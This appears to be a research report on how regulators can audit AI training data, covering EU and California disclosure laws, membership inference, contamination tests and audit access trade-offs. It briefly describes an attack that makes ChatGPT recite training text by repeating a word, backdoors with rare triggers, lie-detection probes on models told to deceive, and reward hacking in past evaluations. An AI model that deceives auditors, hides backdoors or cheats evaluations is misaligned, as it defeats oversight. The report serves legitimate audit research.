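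In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Of the five documents they assessed, the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft had not labelled it as the legally required summary, and answered one of its questions about data sources by saying that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

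Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large companies were delaying, since the AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Many summaries did appear around that date. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 on 7 August. Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, including to some developers that had not published a summary. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

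AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one, according to the lab's preliminary analysis. The tally now includes summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, but in early August the lab had found only one from a Chinese company. The timing suggests that enforcement helped, though the lab also had longer to search.

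The quality of the summaries has improved less. Of the 64 graded so far, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scores above C+ on either measure, and most from these companies get D+ for usefulness. The top grades go mainly to small companies and open projects. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which version, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. Some wrote that they "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they used it.

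The evaluators did not compare the answers with the training data, so a high grade shows only that a company filled in the form well. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because its model used only licensed data, which the template asks very little about. The AI Office could use the grades to decide which companies to question first, and asking for the missing Common Crawl versions would be an easy way to start.

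### The fuller documentation kept for the AI Office

Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also complete a *Model Documentation Form*. The form covers the data used for training, testing and validation, the training process and the computing resources, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies give some of it to firms that build on the model, but the AI Office receives its part only if it submits a request stating a legal basis and purpose. Companies must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on sale, so a description may still exist after the developer has deleted the data.

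If the form gives the number of parameters (P) and the training compute (C), the Office can estimate the number of tokens (D) with the formula C ≈ 6PD and compare the result with the developer's description. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, however, objected that open text boxes let companies give sparse descriptions, and proposed specific criteria for matters such as data curation. The Office can address this by using Article 91 to request particular figures, such as the number of tokens from each source.

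### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available in the state to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of what the summary must cover: the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, whether collection continues, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU summary, California's describes the data but doesn't let anyone search them.

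Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late 2025 to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case against it continues. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). The judge also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July the Knight Institute,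 which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief supporting greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

Even if xAI wins, the trade-secret argument would be weaker against a regulator that inspects data in confidence, because competitors would learn nothing. The March ruling also suggests that a company claiming a trade secret should expect to identify the specific secret and explain how disclosure would harm the company.

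### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference usually relies on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better after training on it. Since some texts are easy to predict anyway, better versions of the test compare the model with reference models that never saw the text:

s(x) = L_ref(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the prediction error of the model under test on text x, and L_ref(x) is the reference models' average error. A high score suggests that x was in the training data.

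Researchers often measure such tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. A large model usually sees each document only once or a few times among billions, so each document has a tiny effect on the model's predictions. Unseen texts also share many phrases with training texts, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Some earlier successes came from comparing old training texts with newer unseen ones, which a test can distinguish by their dates or topics without detecting membership.

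Stronger tests need many reference models trained on similar data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used such models and still reported an AUROC below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen texts finds only about 6 per cent of the training texts, so an authority could not base an accusation about a single document on its result.

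The test works better on text that the developer repeated many times in training, and on small fine-tuning sets that the model was trained on more than once. It can also work on a large collection. Suppose scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training on a text raises its score by 0.02. For one text, the AUROC is about 0.51. But if an examiner compares 10,000 articles from one newspaper with 10,000 similar articles the model cannot have seen, the average difference of 0.02 is 2.8 times its standard error. If training had no effect on scores, a gap that large would appear in only about one in 400 such comparisons.

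Suitable unseen articles are hard to find. Later articles cover different events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A publisher's unpublished drafts from the same months would be a better comparison.

### Testing the order of benchmark questions

For contamination there is a neater test, by Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Most benchmarks are published as a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more likely than any other. The examiner therefore measures the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and measures each version. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original,

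p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If the original ordering scores higher than all 99 shuffled orderings, p = 0.01. The false-alarm rate is therefore known in advance, which is rare among the methods in this reference. For 448 questions of 250 tokens each, testing all 100 orderings takes about 11 million tokens, which costs only around $34 at $3 per million.

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing several benchmarks they had inserted. A more sensitive version of the test, which divides each benchmark file into sections and combines the results, detected the benchmarks inserted ten or more times but missed those inserted once. The test also requires the model's probabilities for given text. Many commercial interfaces do not provide these, though the AI Office could ask for them when it evaluates a model under Article 92.

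A clean result is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test questions. The test relies on the model having seen the questions in their published order, so it misses questions that the developer shuffled or that the model learned from scattered web pages. It will usually miss paraphrases and translations too.

### Getting a model to recite its training data

An examiner can also give a model the beginning of a text and see whether the model continues it word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes produced training text instead. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by searching a large collection of web text. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which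 researchers extracted books from commercial models.

If a model recites a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that the text, or a close copy, was in its training data. It doesn't show whether the developer had a licence, or which dataset the text came from, since people quote books and articles all over the web. Models can also complete some passages after researchers have removed every exact copy from the data, as described earlier. Failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the data, because models memorise only a small part of their training text and developers add filters that block long quotations. An authority should ask to test a version without those filters.

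This makes extraction useful for challenging a developer's account. If a model reproduces several chapters of a book whose publisher is not in the developer's records, the authority has a specific reason to demand the data.

### Trading access for queries and computing

Some audits depend less on deep access than others. Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor does with different combinations of computing power, number of queries or transcripts (which they call "data"), and access to the model, from its answers alone to its internal layers. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work. They did not test access to training datasets.

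| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting switched answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| "Data" | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Effect of more "data" | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it |
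| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then hardly at all |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest probes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups,

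Δ = | E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0] |.

An auditor can calculate the difference in a model's approval rates between two groups from the model's answers alone, so the main limit is how many answers the auditor can collect. If the model approves about half of each group, 100 queries split equally between the groups give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and 10,000 queries reduce it to about two.

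When answers were switched, extra queries could not replace access to the model's layers. With only the answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because the false answer is a genuine output of the model for a different input. Access to the layer closest to the input helped, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers have lost.

For detecting lies, access to the model's internal layers and more transcripts could partly replace each other. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one layer. Having both raised it to 0.98. But these probes learned to recognise one kind of lie, told by models that had been instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and more transcripts sometimes made it worse,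 possibly because the probe had become too specialised. A regulator should not buy a lie detector based on its results for the kind of lie it was trained on.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and the trade-offs may differ for commercial systems. Nobody has yet measured how many queries would make up for a missing training dataset. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding access to training data as a dimension in future work.

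### Testing behaviour or reading data

There is a good argument for putting most of a regulator's effort into testing the model. Systems harm the public through what they do, and the data are only an indirect guide to that. A model may have learned almost nothing from hazardous text in its training data, and it can pick up a preference from number sequences that look meaningless. A test measures the combined effect of the data, the training method and any safeguards. If the regulator writes its own questions and keeps them secret, it can get an uncontaminated score without finding out whether older tests had leaked into the training data. Testing also doesn't require a secure room or an index of trillions of tokens.

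The argument for testing the model instead of examining its data is strongest for common situations. An authority can check whether a hiring tool treats older applicants worse by submitting thousands of matched applications, and the result will be more convincing than a count of older people in the training set.

Testing the model works least well for finding backdoors with rare triggers. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Access to the data can greatly narrow the search, as it did for the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested.

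A regulator also learns little about causes from tests. If a model gives worse medical advice in Polish, the cause may be too little Polish text, poor translations or a biased grader, and each needs a different remedy. A good result doesn't show whether the model recognised the test, though training records may offer clues.

A regulator without the data should therefore test the model first and use any suspicious result to justify a narrow demand for the data behind it. A clean result is not a reason to drop a demand for data that could reveal backdoors.

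### What each form of access allows

In the table below, "possible" means an examiner can get a usable answer and estimate its errors. "Partial" means the examiner can find some problems or narrow the search, but cannot rule problems out. "Full data" includes transcripts, graders and training records where the analysis needs them. Remote queries return counts and short extracts. The ratings for developer-run code apply only if the authority can check that the developer ran the code honestly on the real data.

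| Analysis | Full data | Remote query | Developer-run code | Summary | Model only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Partial | Partial | Partial | Impossible | Partial | Logs and fingerprints expose many omissions, and recited text can expose a few. Small ones may escape every check. |
| Measuring how common a type of material is | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | A random sample is enough, but summaries give no exact proportions. |
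| Finding exact copies of test questions | Possible | Possible | Possible | Partial | Partial | A search finds them. A summary's end date can only rule out later tests, and the order test misses scattered copies. |
| Finding reworded test questions | Possible | Partial | Possible | Partial | Partial | Search by meaning needs the text. New questions can reveal an inflated score but not its source. |
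| Finding poison with a known source or trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Partial | A search finds the documents. Trying the trigger on the model shows only its effect. |
| Finding unknown backdoors or hidden aims | Partial | Partial | Partial | Impossible | Partial | Data can suggest what to test, but some poison looks harmless. |
| Tracing an output to its causes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Impossible | Impossible | Searches and attribution suggest documents. Proof usually requires retraining. |
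| Finding known illegal images | Possible | Partial | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Someone must compute fingerprints from the stored images, which many query tools cannot do. |
| Checking a filter for hazardous text | Possible | Partial | Possible | Impossible | Partial | Rerunning the filter needs the documents. Tests of the model show only what it knows. |
| Finding coverage gaps | Possible | Possible | Possible | Partial | Partial | Counts need records of each group. A summary lists languages without shares, and tests show errors but not missing data. |
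| Finding reward hacking in past evaluations | Possible | Partial | Possible | Impossible | Partial | Reviewers need whole transcripts. New tests show whether a model tends to cheat, not whether it cheated before. |
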